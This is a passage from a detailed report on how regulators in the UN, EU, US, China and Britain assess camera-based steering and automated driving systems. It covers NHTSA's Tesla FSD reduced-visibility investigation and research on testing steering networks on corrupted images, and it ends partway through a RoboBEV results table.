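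Miles driven still count as evidence, because real-world driving is one of the three kinds of testing, but they are no longer enough on their own. A manufacturer with 10 million kilometres of sunny motorway driving would have to explain what that driving contributes to a claim about rain. Foretellix, which sells software that measures coverage, overstates the change when it concludes from the text that miles driven are not evidence.

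The regulation lets the manufacturer choose the metric and target, and that choice can greatly change the result. NIST, the American standards institute, describes one family of metrics that counts combinations of conditions. In its example, four tests vary four yes/no settings. Only two of the six possible pairs of settings appear in all four yes/no combinations, so coverage is 2/6, or 33.3%.

The same idea works for a steering network. Take four conditions with three values each: light, road surface, lane markings and the shape of the road. They can combine in 81 ways. The following nine tests are enough to include every pair of values:

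| Test | Light | Surface | Markings | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Fresh | Straight |
| 2 | Day | Wet | Worn | Tight bend |
| 3 | Day | Slushy | Yellow roadworks lines | Gentle bend |
| 4 | Low sun | Dry | Worn | Gentle bend |
| 5 | Low sun | Wet | Yellow roadworks lines | Straight |
| 6 | Low sun | Slushy | Fresh | Tight bend |
| 7 | Night | Dry | Yellow roadworks lines | Tight bend |
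| 8 | Night | Wet | Fresh | Gentle bend |
| 9 | Night | Slushy | Worn | Straight |

The nine tests include every pair of values, so pair coverage is 100%. For example, low sun occurs with a wet road in test 5 and with worn paint in test 4, and a wet road occurs with worn paint in test 2. No test combines all three, the conditions that drew the car towards the oncoming lane in the earlier example. The tests include 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three values (33%) and nine of the 81 full combinations (11%). The manufacturer could truthfully report 100%, 33% or 11% for the same nine tests, so an authority learns very little from the percentage alone.

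Real ODDs are much larger. Safe Autonomy (2020) lists traffic rules, the condition of the markings and the types of vehicles on the road, as well as weather and light. Ten conditions with three values each give 59,049 combinations, and simulation is the only practical way to test most of them. A team could also easily forget rare conditions, such as the snow that, according to the same post, a vehicle operating only in Las Vegas will occasionally encounter.

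A list of conditions may also omit some that its writers did not think of. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) therefore propose metrics for whether the scenarios that engineers extract from driving data cover everything relevant in the ODD, and whether they cover everything relevant in the recordings themselves. The second kind of metric helps to reveal omissions in the list. For example, few ODD descriptions mention seams of tar, but recordings of ordinary roads contain many of them. A team that finds many kilometres of recordings matching none of its scenarios knows that its list is too short.

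Even full coverage of a good list does not measure how often the car fails in each condition. One pass through each of the nine tests satisfies the pair metric but would probably miss a fault that appears in one pass out of 20. Coverage also applies to what the vehicle has to do. If the engineers record the distance to the lane line in only six of the nine tests, they have covered every pair of conditions but have no evidence about lane position from the other three tests. A useful target would specify the combinations, the number of independent passes through each one and the quantity to measure.

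### How the authority checks the work

Paragraph 8.3.2 of Regulation 185 covers the authority's assessment of the manufacturer's tests. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal for the guidance, would let an assessor who notices a missing situation name it and request more evidence under an agreed protocol. The assessor could also ask for variations on tests the manufacturer has already run, such as fog at night if every fog recording comes from daytime.

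Under paragraph 8.3.3.1, confirmatory tests are tests that the authority conducts itself or has a technical service conduct. They spot-check the manufacturer's evidence and cannot replace it. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026), another proposal for the guidance, has assessors choose the scenarios according to the ADS feature, its ODD and the claims in the safety case. They may use simulation if the scenario is within the toolchain's scope. The detailed rules for confirmatory track tests in GTR 26 apply only when an authority conducts or requires such tests, so it seems that not every approval has to involve a test track.

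Under guidance proposed in July 2026 and listed by UNECE, an assessor who gets poor results in a confirmatory test gives them to the manufacturer, which runs the same tests. If the manufacturer's results agree, it must develop a remedy and provide evidence for it. If they differ, the two sides discuss the discrepancy and agree on what to do next.

A steering network's path can vary from run to run, so an assessor and a manufacturer can both measure correctly and get different results. If a car leaves its lane in one pass out of ten, the assessor may see a departure, while a manufacturer that repeats the test five times has a 59% chance of seeing none (0.9⁵). The two sides would then discuss why their results differ, when they should be discussing the 10% failure rate. The guidance would work better if it required enough repetitions to estimate a failure rate and counted one confirmed departure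 as a finding, whatever the later runs showed.

In a paper of September 2026, Britain compared the requirements in sections 6 and 7 of the regulation with the assessment rules in section 8. It found that some requirements have no specific assessment rule and some assessment rules have no matching requirement. It asked whether the negotiators should keep section 8 as it is, align it, simplify it or remove it. A requirement without an assessment rule creates uncertainty for manufacturers, because one authority may accept a short explanation where another wants a month of testing.

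### Artificial intelligence in the texts

The rules for automated driving apply to whatever software does the driving, but the draft GTR included a statement on the use of artificial intelligence. CLEPA and OICA, the trade associations for suppliers and car makers, tried to clarify that statement in *ADS* (2025). The negotiators have listed the harder questions for a second phase of work, including end-to-end AI, thresholds for system updates and "software parameter adaptation".

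Learning in service would most naturally fall under that last heading. If a network kept adjusting its parameters in each customer's car, every car would soon have a different network, which fits badly with the existing approach to approval. Under Regulation 2022/1426, for instance, an identification or version number must show which software was running at each recorded event. If the parameters drift from car to car, the same number no longer identifies the same behaviour. A manufacturer can avoid the problem by collecting data from its vehicles, training centrally and releasing a new version that it has tested, as companies usually do anyway.

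Japan has asked for special attention to end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model performs the whole driving task. Cars with such systems are already on the road. In October 2026, Japan acknowledged the systems' benefits, such as flexible responses to traffic and less dependence on expensive detailed maps. It also raised concerns that their decisions are hard to inspect, that tests are hard to reproduce, and that accident investigators may be unable to find the root cause. Japan proposes a cautious approach in which negotiators first identify the issues, then discuss whether such systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the text.

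The Netherlands suggested a different route later that month. Manufacturers would operate an AI management system alongside their existing systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. It would cover data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring in use. According to the Dutch presentation, one advantage is that regulators would not need AI-specific test procedures or have to re-approve model updates. Doing without AI-specific test procedures is easier to accept than doing without re-approval. A company can keep perfect records of its data and still release a network that handles wet roads worse than the previous one, and only a test of the new version will reveal that.

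A separate UN working group on AI, which Britain and Germany proposed in March 2025, is trying to give all vehicle negotiators a common reference. It was to review the literature, write guidance on best practice and report back before anyone considered further steps. The EU insisted that the group's results should leave open whether binding requirements follow.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises the group's draft of April 2026, which defines AI-based systems as connectionist systems trained with machine learning. "Connectionist" refers to networks of many simple connected units, so the definition includes every steering network and excludes hand-written rules, however complex. The draft covers perception, planning, motion control and end-to-end systems, and sorts the risks by stage: specification, model architecture and training, data management, verification and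 validation, and monitoring in use. It notes that current provisions may need evaluation with regard to testing and updating AI.

At its June 2026 meeting in London, the group limited the use cases to driving functions and asked for another year, until June 2027, to submit a formal document, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On the current timetable, Regulation 185 will have been in force for more than four months by then, so the first authorities to examine a steering network under it will have to decide for themselves what counts as good evidence about training data.

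### Outcomes or fixed tests

Regulation 185 leaves much of the testing to the manufacturer because its negotiators distrusted fixed tests, with good reason. An airport shuttle and a motorway lorry have little in common that a single test could measure. Developers also tend to optimise for a fixed test, which is easy to do with a neural network, even by accident. A developer who adds thousands of images of the official test track to the training data will get an excellent result there but may gain nothing on other roads. As the five-minute test shows, no test that an authority can practically run will establish the failure rates that matter.

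Fixed rules also tend to be written for a particular design. A test that scored how accurately a car detects lane lines would suit a modular system but would make little sense for openpilot, which does not steer by the lane lines it displays. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which lobbies for car makers in the United States, supported ratifying the GTR and wants regulatory guidance to be technology-neutral, though it listed issues to settle before the GTR is used there.

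The objections concern the people who apply the rules more than the theory behind them. How strictly a safety case of several thousand pages is reviewed depends on the assessor, who under the 1958 Agreement works in one country while the vehicles may drive in many. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the draft's requirements on the competence of approval authorities would also bind authorities that merely receive an approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Britain's representative replied that they apply only to the authority that grants it. That is reasonable, since the receiving authority assesses nothing, but it leaves the receiving country dependent on the competence of an assessor it did not choose.

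Fixed tests also make it possible to compare vehicles. If two robotaxi companies choose their own coverage metrics, nobody can tell which vehicle copes better with glare. The public cannot read the confidential parts of a safety case, but anyone can understand that a car stayed in its lane on ten wet evenings out of ten. The texts moved further away from common numerical values during drafting. A June 2026 change to GTR 26 replaced provisional values in a table with examples.

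Some governments and safety groups want more detail than the UN texts provide. China's representative announced that its national regulation would build on the GTR with additional, more detailed provisions. While the EU was drafting its rules, ETSC asked for a test of how a vehicle behaves at different types of ODD boundary, including whether it carries out the minimal risk manoeuvre correctly. It also wanted acceptance criteria that were based on recent accident data for the area and service in question and stricter than the current safety level of traffic. A boundary test is especially relevant to cameras because failing to detect fog is as dangerous as steering badly in it.

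The EU's 2026 rules for valet parking combine both approaches. They list scenarios, such as an object in the first metre of a ramp or just behind a curve. The manufacturer selects those that fit its ODD, and the authority may require more and sets the pass and fail criteria. The car must avoid every collision in these scenarios, which is realistic at no more than 30 km/h. However, the manufacturer still sets part of the standard itself, because it specifies the "smallest relevant object" that the car can detect.

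Public roads are too varied for a complete list of test conditions, but a short list would still be useful. It could include low sun on wet asphalt, fog at a measured visibility and yellow lines over white ones, which most vehicles on European roads will meet. Such tests can reveal an unsafe vehicle, although passing them does not prove that a vehicle is safe. If a vehicle leaves its lane in one pass out of five, 20 independent passes will reveal the fault with a probability of almost 99%. An authority could run these tests in a few days and spend the rest of its time on the safety case.

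The second-phase group, which first meets in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, could add such tests. Its mandate requires proposals to be performance-based and technology-neutral, and a limit on how far a car may stray from its lane in measured fog would be both. GlobalAutoRegs reports plans for at least two rounds of amendments, with the final drafts due by January 2029.

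## Rules in the United States, China and the United Kingdom

Under the European and UN rules, an authority examines a steering network before any customer uses it, whereas in the United States manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA checks afterwards. China requires government approval and is making its technical rules much more detailed. Britain is keeping type approval for driver assistance and adding a separate authorisation for self-driving vehicles.

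### Self-certification in practice

The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards cover features including brakes, lamps, mirrors and stability control. By law, each standard must be practicable and stated in objective terms, so that the manufacturer and NHTSA can run the same test and expect the same result. As of December 2026, none sets a performance requirement for automated steering at any level of automation. A company can therefore sell a lane-keeping network without giving NHTSA any evidence of how it performs in low sun.

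A federal standard can specify the light in which a system must work. The May 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking requires new cars to brake for vehicles and pedestrians, and it includes pedestrian tests in the dark. In 2026 the government moved the deadline for meeting the rule from September 2029 to 2031 (NHTSA, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*).

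The Tesla Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, is a clear recent example of self-certification. Tesla certified that the car met every applicable standard and began commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). It then ordered Tesla to answer 21 requests under oath, including one about the brake standard, which requires a foot control for the brakes (Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026)). NHTSA first set a deadline of 30 September and later moved it to 30 October, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026). Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox was more cautious and obtained a temporary exemption from eight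 standards.

The standards that Primary Ignition lists from the order cover brakes, controls, displays, turn signals, mirrors and stability control, but not whether the cameras can find the lane. A Cybercab with a brake pedal would raise far fewer legal questions, even if its steering were the same.

Current federal rulemaking mainly removes such obstacles. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed adapting the brake standard to vehicles with an automated driving system (ADS), and Primary Ignition expects no change to take effect before 2028. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a House bill, would require ADS makers to prepare a safety case.

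### GTR 26 in Washington

GTR 26, the UN's global regulation for automated driving, could fill the gap for ADS. Before the vote, NHTSA asked the public whether the draft was technically feasible, whether it conflicted with federal standards, how it would affect innovation and what data supported or challenged it. NHTSA later extended the comment period by 15 days. The United States was among the parties that led the work, according to China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026). *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the American delegation joined six others, including China, Britain and the EU, in asking for a mandate to amend the text. The guide's compiler prepared it with language models and checked it with experts in China.

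The United States therefore supports the regulation abroad, but no federal standard incorporates it. One difficulty is that the law requires standards to be stated in objective terms, and two competent assessors can disagree about whether a safety case is convincing. NHTSA could avoid this by requiring only that a manufacturer have a safety case with specified contents. The manufacturer would then certify that the document exists, and NHTSA might not read it until after a crash.

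### California's permits

States may not set their own vehicle performance standards where a federal standard exists, but they license drivers and control who operates on their roads. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public deployment. A company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers.

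An applicant for deployment in California must describe its ODD and name common conditions in which the vehicle cannot drive itself reliably, such as fog, snow, black ice and wet roads. It must also certify that it is satisfied, based on its own tests, that the vehicles are safe. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles can refuse or suspend a permit, so it has real control over deployment, although the company still produces most of the evidence.

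In April 2025 the department proposed a minimum of 50,000 test miles for light vehicles at each permit stage, which is about 1,600 hours at 50 km/h. If no wrong steering movement occurred in that time, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such movements would be one in about 540 hours. The limit for a driverless vehicle in the earlier low-sun example was one in a million hours.

None of these permits applies to Level 2 systems. A Tesla owner can use Full Self-Driving (FSD) Supervised in San Francisco in any weather, while a robotaxi company needs a permit to operate there.

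### Crash reports, investigations and recalls

Because nobody approves these systems in advance, NHTSA depends on learning about crashes quickly. Since June 2021, its Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system or an ADS was in use during the 30 seconds before impact. The most serious categories include deaths, injuries that need hospital treatment, and collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. In June 2025, NHTSA relaxed the order, giving companies five days instead of one to file the most urgent reports.

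The order's crash list does not include distance driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from it. It also leaves out any swerve that a driver corrected. Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold details as confidential business information. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three further deaths in the filings and questioned how much the public can learn from the redacted records.

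If the reports suggest a defect, NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation. It may upgrade this to an engineering analysis, a deeper study that can lead to a request for a recall. Manufacturers usually recall vehicles voluntarily before NHTSA orders them to. A recall of driving software may only require a software update. In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than two million cars because Autopilot's checks on driver attention were too weak, and it fixed them with an update.

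Other investigations end without a remedy. On 2 July 2026, NHTSA closed an investigation of about four years into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

### Sun glare, fog and dust: the FSD investigation

On 28 November 2023, a Tesla with FSD engaged was involved in a fatal crash in reduced visibility. Tesla submitted its report on the crash seven months later, on 27 June 2024. The next day it began developing an update to the software that detects when camera visibility is poor, which NHTSA calls the degradation detection system. Tesla introduced this system in 2021, when it began removing radar from its cars and relying on cameras alone.

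On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD, covering an estimated 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One killed a pedestrian and another reportedly caused an injury. Investigators wanted to know whether FSD could detect such conditions and respond properly, whether similar crashes had happened, and what Tesla had changed.

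By March 2026 the investigators had identified nine crashes, still with one death. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes a consistent pattern in which the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers led the investigators to further crashes of this kind, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

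Two findings weaken the usual argument that a software update solves the problem. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. Tesla also told the investigators that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes that this may have led to under-reporting.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis and added six recent incidents to examine. The addition of newer model years had raised the number of vehicles to about 3.2 million. NHTSA had also narrowed its description of the problem, from a failure to react properly to reduced visibility in 2024 to a failure "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately" in 2026. This is the right focus for a Level 2 system, because the driver can compensate for a blinded camera only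 if they know about it in time.

The next step was a letter with 24 numbered requests, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July 2026. Much of what NHTSA wants would belong in a good approval file:

- the time between fog or glare coming into view and the system recognising it, and from there to the alert and to disengagement
- the maximum distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sunlight, with the visibility or fog density where Tesla knows it
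- the number of training, validation and test images with fog, glare or dust
- how often the detection software was right, missed a degraded picture or raised a false alarm
- a list of the reduced-visibility conditions that the system cannot recognise

NHTSA also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It requests every document related to an internal Tesla paper titled "Radar Saves Us". Another request covers changes Tesla made to reduce false detections and needless braking, including any effect on missed detections. NHTSA closed its case on unexpected braking that same day. Raising a detection threshold so that the car stops braking at harmless haze may also stop it from warning about dangerous haze.

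Public statements about a system also affect how closely people supervise it. NHTSA lists 15 examples, including Elon Musk's post that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and asks whether each is accurate.

To judge how serious nine crashes are, NHTSA needs to know how far the cars drove. It has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode since July 2024, but not by weather. If the cars drove only one kilometre in 500 in glare, fog or dust, and every counted crash happened there, the crash rate per kilometre in those conditions would be 500 times the overall rate, even if the overall rate was low.

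Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. As of early December, NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor the end of the case. Drivers can still use FSD in low sun, more than three years after the fatal crash.

### China's mandatory standards

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) decides which vehicle models may enter the market. Until recently its technical standards for automated driving functions were largely voluntary. In 2026 the government adopted two mandatory ones:

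| Standard | Covers | Published | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB 47955-2026 | Level 2 driver assistance | 27 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| GB 44721-2026 | Levels 3 and 4, except automated parking | 30 July 2026 | 1 July 2027 |

About 70% of new passenger cars in China have Level 2 systems, and over 30% can follow a navigation route, according to Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). The Level 2 standard sets separate requirements for systems that keep to one lane, systems that also change lanes, and systems that follow a route. Examiners check documents and run tests on tracks and public roads. According to the ministry's comparison, reported in Beijing News' *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), the Chinese text is more detailed than UN Regulation 171 on operating conditions and driver monitoring, and adds track scenarios with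 set procedures and pass conditions.

The consultation draft, MIIT's *智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求* (2025), shows how this would work for steering, though the final wording may differ. Its limits on lateral acceleration and jerk match the main ones in Regulation 171. In the lane-keeping test, no wheel may cross the inner edge of a lane marking. Before a driver can switch the system on, the system must confirm that the driver has completed training in its use.

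For motorways, the manufacturer must describe at least twelve elements of the operating conditions, including tunnels, roadworks, lane width, time and weather. Glare and the state of the lane markings are not on this minimum list. The draft also sets no minimum visibility in metres below which assistance must end. As in Europe, the manufacturer states which boundaries the system can detect and explains why those it cannot detect do no harm.

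Two details of the draft would help a network that fails in low sun to pass. Examiners run each track test once, so a car that fails one run in 20 has a 95% chance of passing a given test, but it would have only a 36% chance of passing 20 independent tests of the same difficulty. On public roads, the system must aim to keep its lane. If an outside factor causes it to fail, examiners use the manufacturer's documents to decide whether it complies, and a manufacturer could argue that the sun is such a factor.

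China's standard for Levels 3 and 4 requires an ADS to be at least as safe as a competent and attentive driver. Examiners assess the company's safety management and its safety file, and third-party laboratories then run confirmatory tests on tracks, on roads and in simulation (ITHome's *我国首部 L3/L4 智能网联汽车自动驾驶系统安全要求强制性国标正式发布* (2026)). Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (2026) reports that the standard introduces a unified set of test scenarios, which is the main difference in method from GTR 26. The ministry's announcements do not list low sun, fog or worn markings among these scenarios.

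China has so far allowed its first Level 3 cars to drive themselves only under narrow conditions. In December 2025 the ministry approved two models. One may drive itself in a single lane at up to 50 km/h in congestion on certain Chongqing expressways, and the other at up to 80 km/h on designated Beijing highways.

A draft revision of China's Road Traffic Safety Law would require automated vehicles to pass a test of traffic-rule compliance at a qualified institution before market access. Six draft guides on AI in vehicles, including one on testing end-to-end systems, are open for comment until 10 December 2026 (*Chinese Automated Driving Standards*). In September 2026, the Supreme People's Court confirmed that courts may require manufacturers to hand over complete driving records after a crash.

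### Britain's self-driving test

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a legal decision to the technical approval of a vehicle. A minister may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it meets two conditions. The vehicle must have a feature that its maker intends to let it travel autonomously, with nobody monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. It must also be capable of doing so safely and legally, which the Act defines as driving to an acceptably safe standard and with an acceptably low risk of committing traffic infractions.

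A Statement of Safety Principles is to explain what these phrases mean. The government must write it with the aim that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads in Great Britain will be safer with these vehicles than without them. The second aim also takes account of the traffic that the vehicles replace, such as buses.

The test applies to the places and circumstances named in the authorisation, so a company could exclude low sun on wet roads from the authorisation if the vehicle can recognise these conditions and deal with them safely. After authorisation, a named company remains responsible for how the vehicle drives. The minister can suspend or withdraw the authorisation, and inspectors can investigate incidents to learn from them without assigning blame. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime.

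Most of this system is not yet operating. As of June 2025, the government planned to pilot taxi-like and bus-like services without a safety driver from spring 2026 and to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. Regulation 185 should enter into force before then, and an approval under it could supply much of the technical evidence for a British authorisation.

Level 2 cars remain under type approval and the UN rules because a person monitors the road. The Act affects them mainly by restricting marketing that could lead people to believe an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself. Several of the statements on NHTSA's list might breach that restriction if made in Britain.

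### Would anyone stop a network that fails in low sun?

| | Level 2, before sale | ADS, before use | After a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No outside examination | No federal approval of the driving; permits in some states, such as California | Crash reports, defect investigation, recall |
| China | Documents, track tests and road tests, under the new standard from January 2027 | Safety file and third-party tests, under the new standard from July 2027 | Driving records, investigation, recall |
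| Great Britain | Type approval under UN rules | Authorisation, planned for the second half of 2027 | Inspectors; suspension or withdrawal for an ADS |

In the United States, a fault in a Level 2 system is found after a crash, unless the manufacturer finds it first. How soon a crash occurs depends on the size of the fleet. The invented figures in the earlier low-sun example give one crash in ten million hours. At that rate, a million cars, each using the system for 100 hours a year, would have about ten such crashes annually, one of them fatal. NHTSA opened the FSD case on the basis of four crashes. A fleet of 10,000 cars with the same usage would have one crash in ten years, and probably nobody would see a pattern.

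China and Britain can stop a faulty network earlier, but only if someone tests it in the conditions where it fails. Suppose a fault appears only in low sun on wet roads, which make up one driving hour in 1,000, and causes a wrong movement about once in ten hours of such driving. A one-minute test in those conditions would have about a 1 in 600 chance of revealing the fault, while thirty hours of testing would have a 95% chance.

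Neither the UN rules nor the published Chinese material requires those 30 hours, but an examiner who thinks of low sun can ask the manufacturer for them or for equivalent evidence. Collecting them on real roads could take a test team most of a winter, because the road has to be wet and the sun is low enough for perhaps an hour at each end of a clear day. A computer can add glare to 30 hours of recorded driving and run the network on it overnight.

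## Testing steering networks on corrupted images

Adding glare to recorded driving is one use of a general method that researchers have applied to steering networks since at least 2017. They start with clean images whose correct answers are known. A small program called a corruption function then blurs each image or adds fog or noise, at several strengths called severities. The researchers run the network on the altered images and measure how much worse it does. The correct answers stay the same, so researchers don't have to wait for real fog or label new images.

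### Corruption error

Many driving benchmarks take their design from image classification. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test set that applies 15 corruptions to photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection in which a network has to name the main object. The corruptions cover noise, blur, weather and digital damage such as heavy JPEG compression. Each has five severities, which gives 75 altered versions of every photograph.

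For each corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a model's error rates at the five severities and divide by the same sum for a baseline model, the early network AlexNet:

corruption error = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

E₃, for example, is the model's error rate at severity 3, and A₃ is AlexNet's. The average of the 15 corruption errors is the mean corruption error (mCE). Dividing by a baseline stops a hard corruption, such as fog, from counting for more than an easy one, such as extra brightness.

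Suppose AlexNet misclassifies 50, 55, 65, 70 and 80% of the photographs at the five fog levels, and a newer model misclassifies 30, 35, 45, 55 and 75%. These rates sum to 320 for AlexNet and 240 for the newer model, so the newer model's corruption error for fog is 240/320, or 75%. The relative corruption error first subtracts each model's error on clean photographs at each level. If the clean errors are 43.5% for AlexNet and 23.9% for the newer model, the real rates for AlexNet and the later network ResNet-50, then fog adds 102.5 points to AlexNet's sum and 120.5 to the newer model's. The relative corruption error is therefore 118%, because fog increases the newer model's error more than AlexNet's, even though the newer model is more accurate at every fog level.

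Hendrycks and Dietterich found a similar pattern in real networks. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the mCE fell from 100% to 76.7%, but the relative mCE did not improve. The newer networks did better on corrupted photographs mainly because they were more accurate on all photographs.

For a car, the unnormalized error rate matters more than either ratio. A corruption error of 75% could mean that 3% of answers are wrong or that 60% are, depending on the baseline's error rate. The mCE also counts all corruptions equally, although Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs in the real world. A car on a foggy coast, for example, encounters fog far more often than pixelation.

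### When the output is an angle

Unlike a classifier's answer, which is either right or wrong, a steering network's angle is nearly always off by some amount. One common score is the mean absolute error, the average size of the error in degrees, regardless of direction. It can hide rare, large errors. Over 100 frames, a network that is 1 degree off in every frame has the same mean absolute error as one that is perfect in 99 frames and 100 degrees off in the other.

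The other common score is accuracy within a tolerance, the share of frames in which the error stays below a set number of degrees. In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering* (2021), Shen, Zheng and colleagues averaged this accuracy over six tolerances (1.5, 3, 7.5, 15, 30 and 75 degrees) and called the result mean accuracy. An error of 10 degrees is within three of the six tolerances, so it scores 50%.

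These tolerances are generous. A tolerance of 75 degrees only makes sense for the steering wheel, which in a typical car turns about 15 times as far as the road wheels. In the earlier example of a bend with a 500-metre radius, the road wheels turn a third of a degree, so the steering wheel turns 5 degrees. A network that steered straight ahead in that bend would be within four of the six tolerances and score 67%.

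Neither score shows whether the bad frames come one at a time or in a row, which largely determines whether the car leaves its lane.

### Which angle counts as correct

A tolerance also needs a reference angle. *DeepTest* (2017) introduces a tool for testing steering networks and applies it to three entries from a competition run by the online school Udacity. The researchers altered images in nine ways, including brightness, contrast, blur, rotation, fog and rain. They accepted an angle on an altered image if its squared difference from the recorded angle was at most λ times the network's average squared error on the original images. With a small λ, the test raises many false alarms, and with a large one it misses real mistakes.

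The allowance therefore grows with the network's own error. The Epoch entry had a mean squared error of 0.10 and the Rambo entry 0.05, so at the same λ Epoch could be 1.4 times as far off as Rambo and still pass. This is acceptable when developers look for bugs by comparing a network with itself, but it is unsuitable as a pass mark for a car because the worse network gets the easier test.

The rule also assumes that the correct steering angle stays the same, which holds for fog and blur but is doubtful for a shifted image. If the lane appears further to the right, the car has usually drifted left and should steer back, which is why DAVE-2's shifted training images came with corrected steering commands. *DeepTest* applies its rule to shifts and rotations only when they are small.

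The researchers chose which altered images to test using neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that respond above a threshold to at least one test image. They made 70,000 variants of 1,000 images and found that different alterations mostly activated different units, so combining them raised coverage. It is less clear that higher coverage makes a better test, because the correlation between coverage and steering angle was 0.78 for Epoch but only about −0.1 for the other two networks.

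Zhong and colleagues used the same kind of tolerance, with λ = 3, to find fragile images. They made 50 variants of each driving-simulator image, half with heavy rain and half with fog. An image's neighbour accuracy is the share of correct steering angles among the image and its variants. Of the images that Epoch handled correctly, 45.8% had a neighbour accuracy below 0.75, so at least 13 of the 51 versions produced a wrong angle. A test on the clean images alone would have counted all of these as successes.

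The same team trained a small second network to use the steering network's internal signals to detect fragile images. By their published counts, it found about 78% of them for Epoch, but only about 45% for DAVE-2 and 36% for the third network, Chauffeur, so a car that relied on it for warnings would miss most of the fragile scenes if it steered with DAVE-2 or Chauffeur.

### Training on corrupted images

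One remedy is to add corrupted images to the training data with their original steering angles. Shen and colleagues compared several ways of doing this. They tested nine simple changes: blur, noise, lens distortion, and shifts in the red, green, blue, hue, saturation and brightness values. To compare the severity of such different changes, they used the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much two sets of images differ in the features that a separate trained network extracts from them. On this scale, steering was most sensitive to brightness and least sensitive to blur and noise.

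In each round of their own method, a program finds the severity at which the network currently does worst for each of the nine changes. It adds the nine resulting sets of images to the clean ones and trains the network on all of them. A final stage trains on clean images only and stops when overall accuracy begins to fall. The method is called gradient-free because the program tries only a few fixed severities and so needs no derivatives of the corruption functions.

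The team then tested the networks on seven ImageNet-C corruptions that were not in the training data: motion blur, zoom blur, pixelation, JPEG compression, snow, frost and fog. The table shows the average gain in mean accuracy, in percentage points, over an NVIDIA-designed network without this training. AugMix, an existing method, blends several random distortions of one picture.

| Training method | Clean images | One trained corruption | Trained corruptions combined | Unseen corruptions |
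|---|---|---|---|---|
| All corrupted images added | −0.4 | +20.0 | +12.0 | +7.9 |
| AugMix | −5.2 | +15.0 | +15.5 | +8.9 |
| Shen and colleagues | +2.1 | +23.9 | +22.1 | +13.8 |

All three methods help with unseen corruptions, but only 40 to 60% as much as they help with single corruptions used in training. The results also depend heavily on the recordings. Shen and colleagues report improvements of "up to 87% and 77%" on combined and unseen corruptions, but these are the best single cases on data from Audi. The average gains were 62 and 33 points on that data, and 18 and 7 points on a small set of Honda recordings.

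Gains from training on one corruption carry over poorly to others because each changes an image differently. Gaussian blur softens edges in all directions, so a network can learn that a lane line may look like a wide, soft band. Motion blur smears the image in one direction, so a line running that way stays sharp while a line across it almost vanishes, and training on soft bands helps little. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite an experiment in which networks trained on one type of blur did not generalize to others, and training on several types could slightly lower performance.

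The seven unseen corruptions in the steering study were also fairly similar to those in the network's training data. Motion blur and zoom blur resemble the Gaussian blur used in training, and snow and frost partly resemble whitening. The 16 corruptions do not include low sun reflected from a wet road.

A benchmark called RoboBEV shows a second limit on corruption training. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, built it to test models that detect vehicles and other objects around the car and place them on a plan seen from above. They applied eight corruptions at three severities and trained five of the models both with and without corrupted images. These are the scores of one model, BEVFormer, on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better:

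| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
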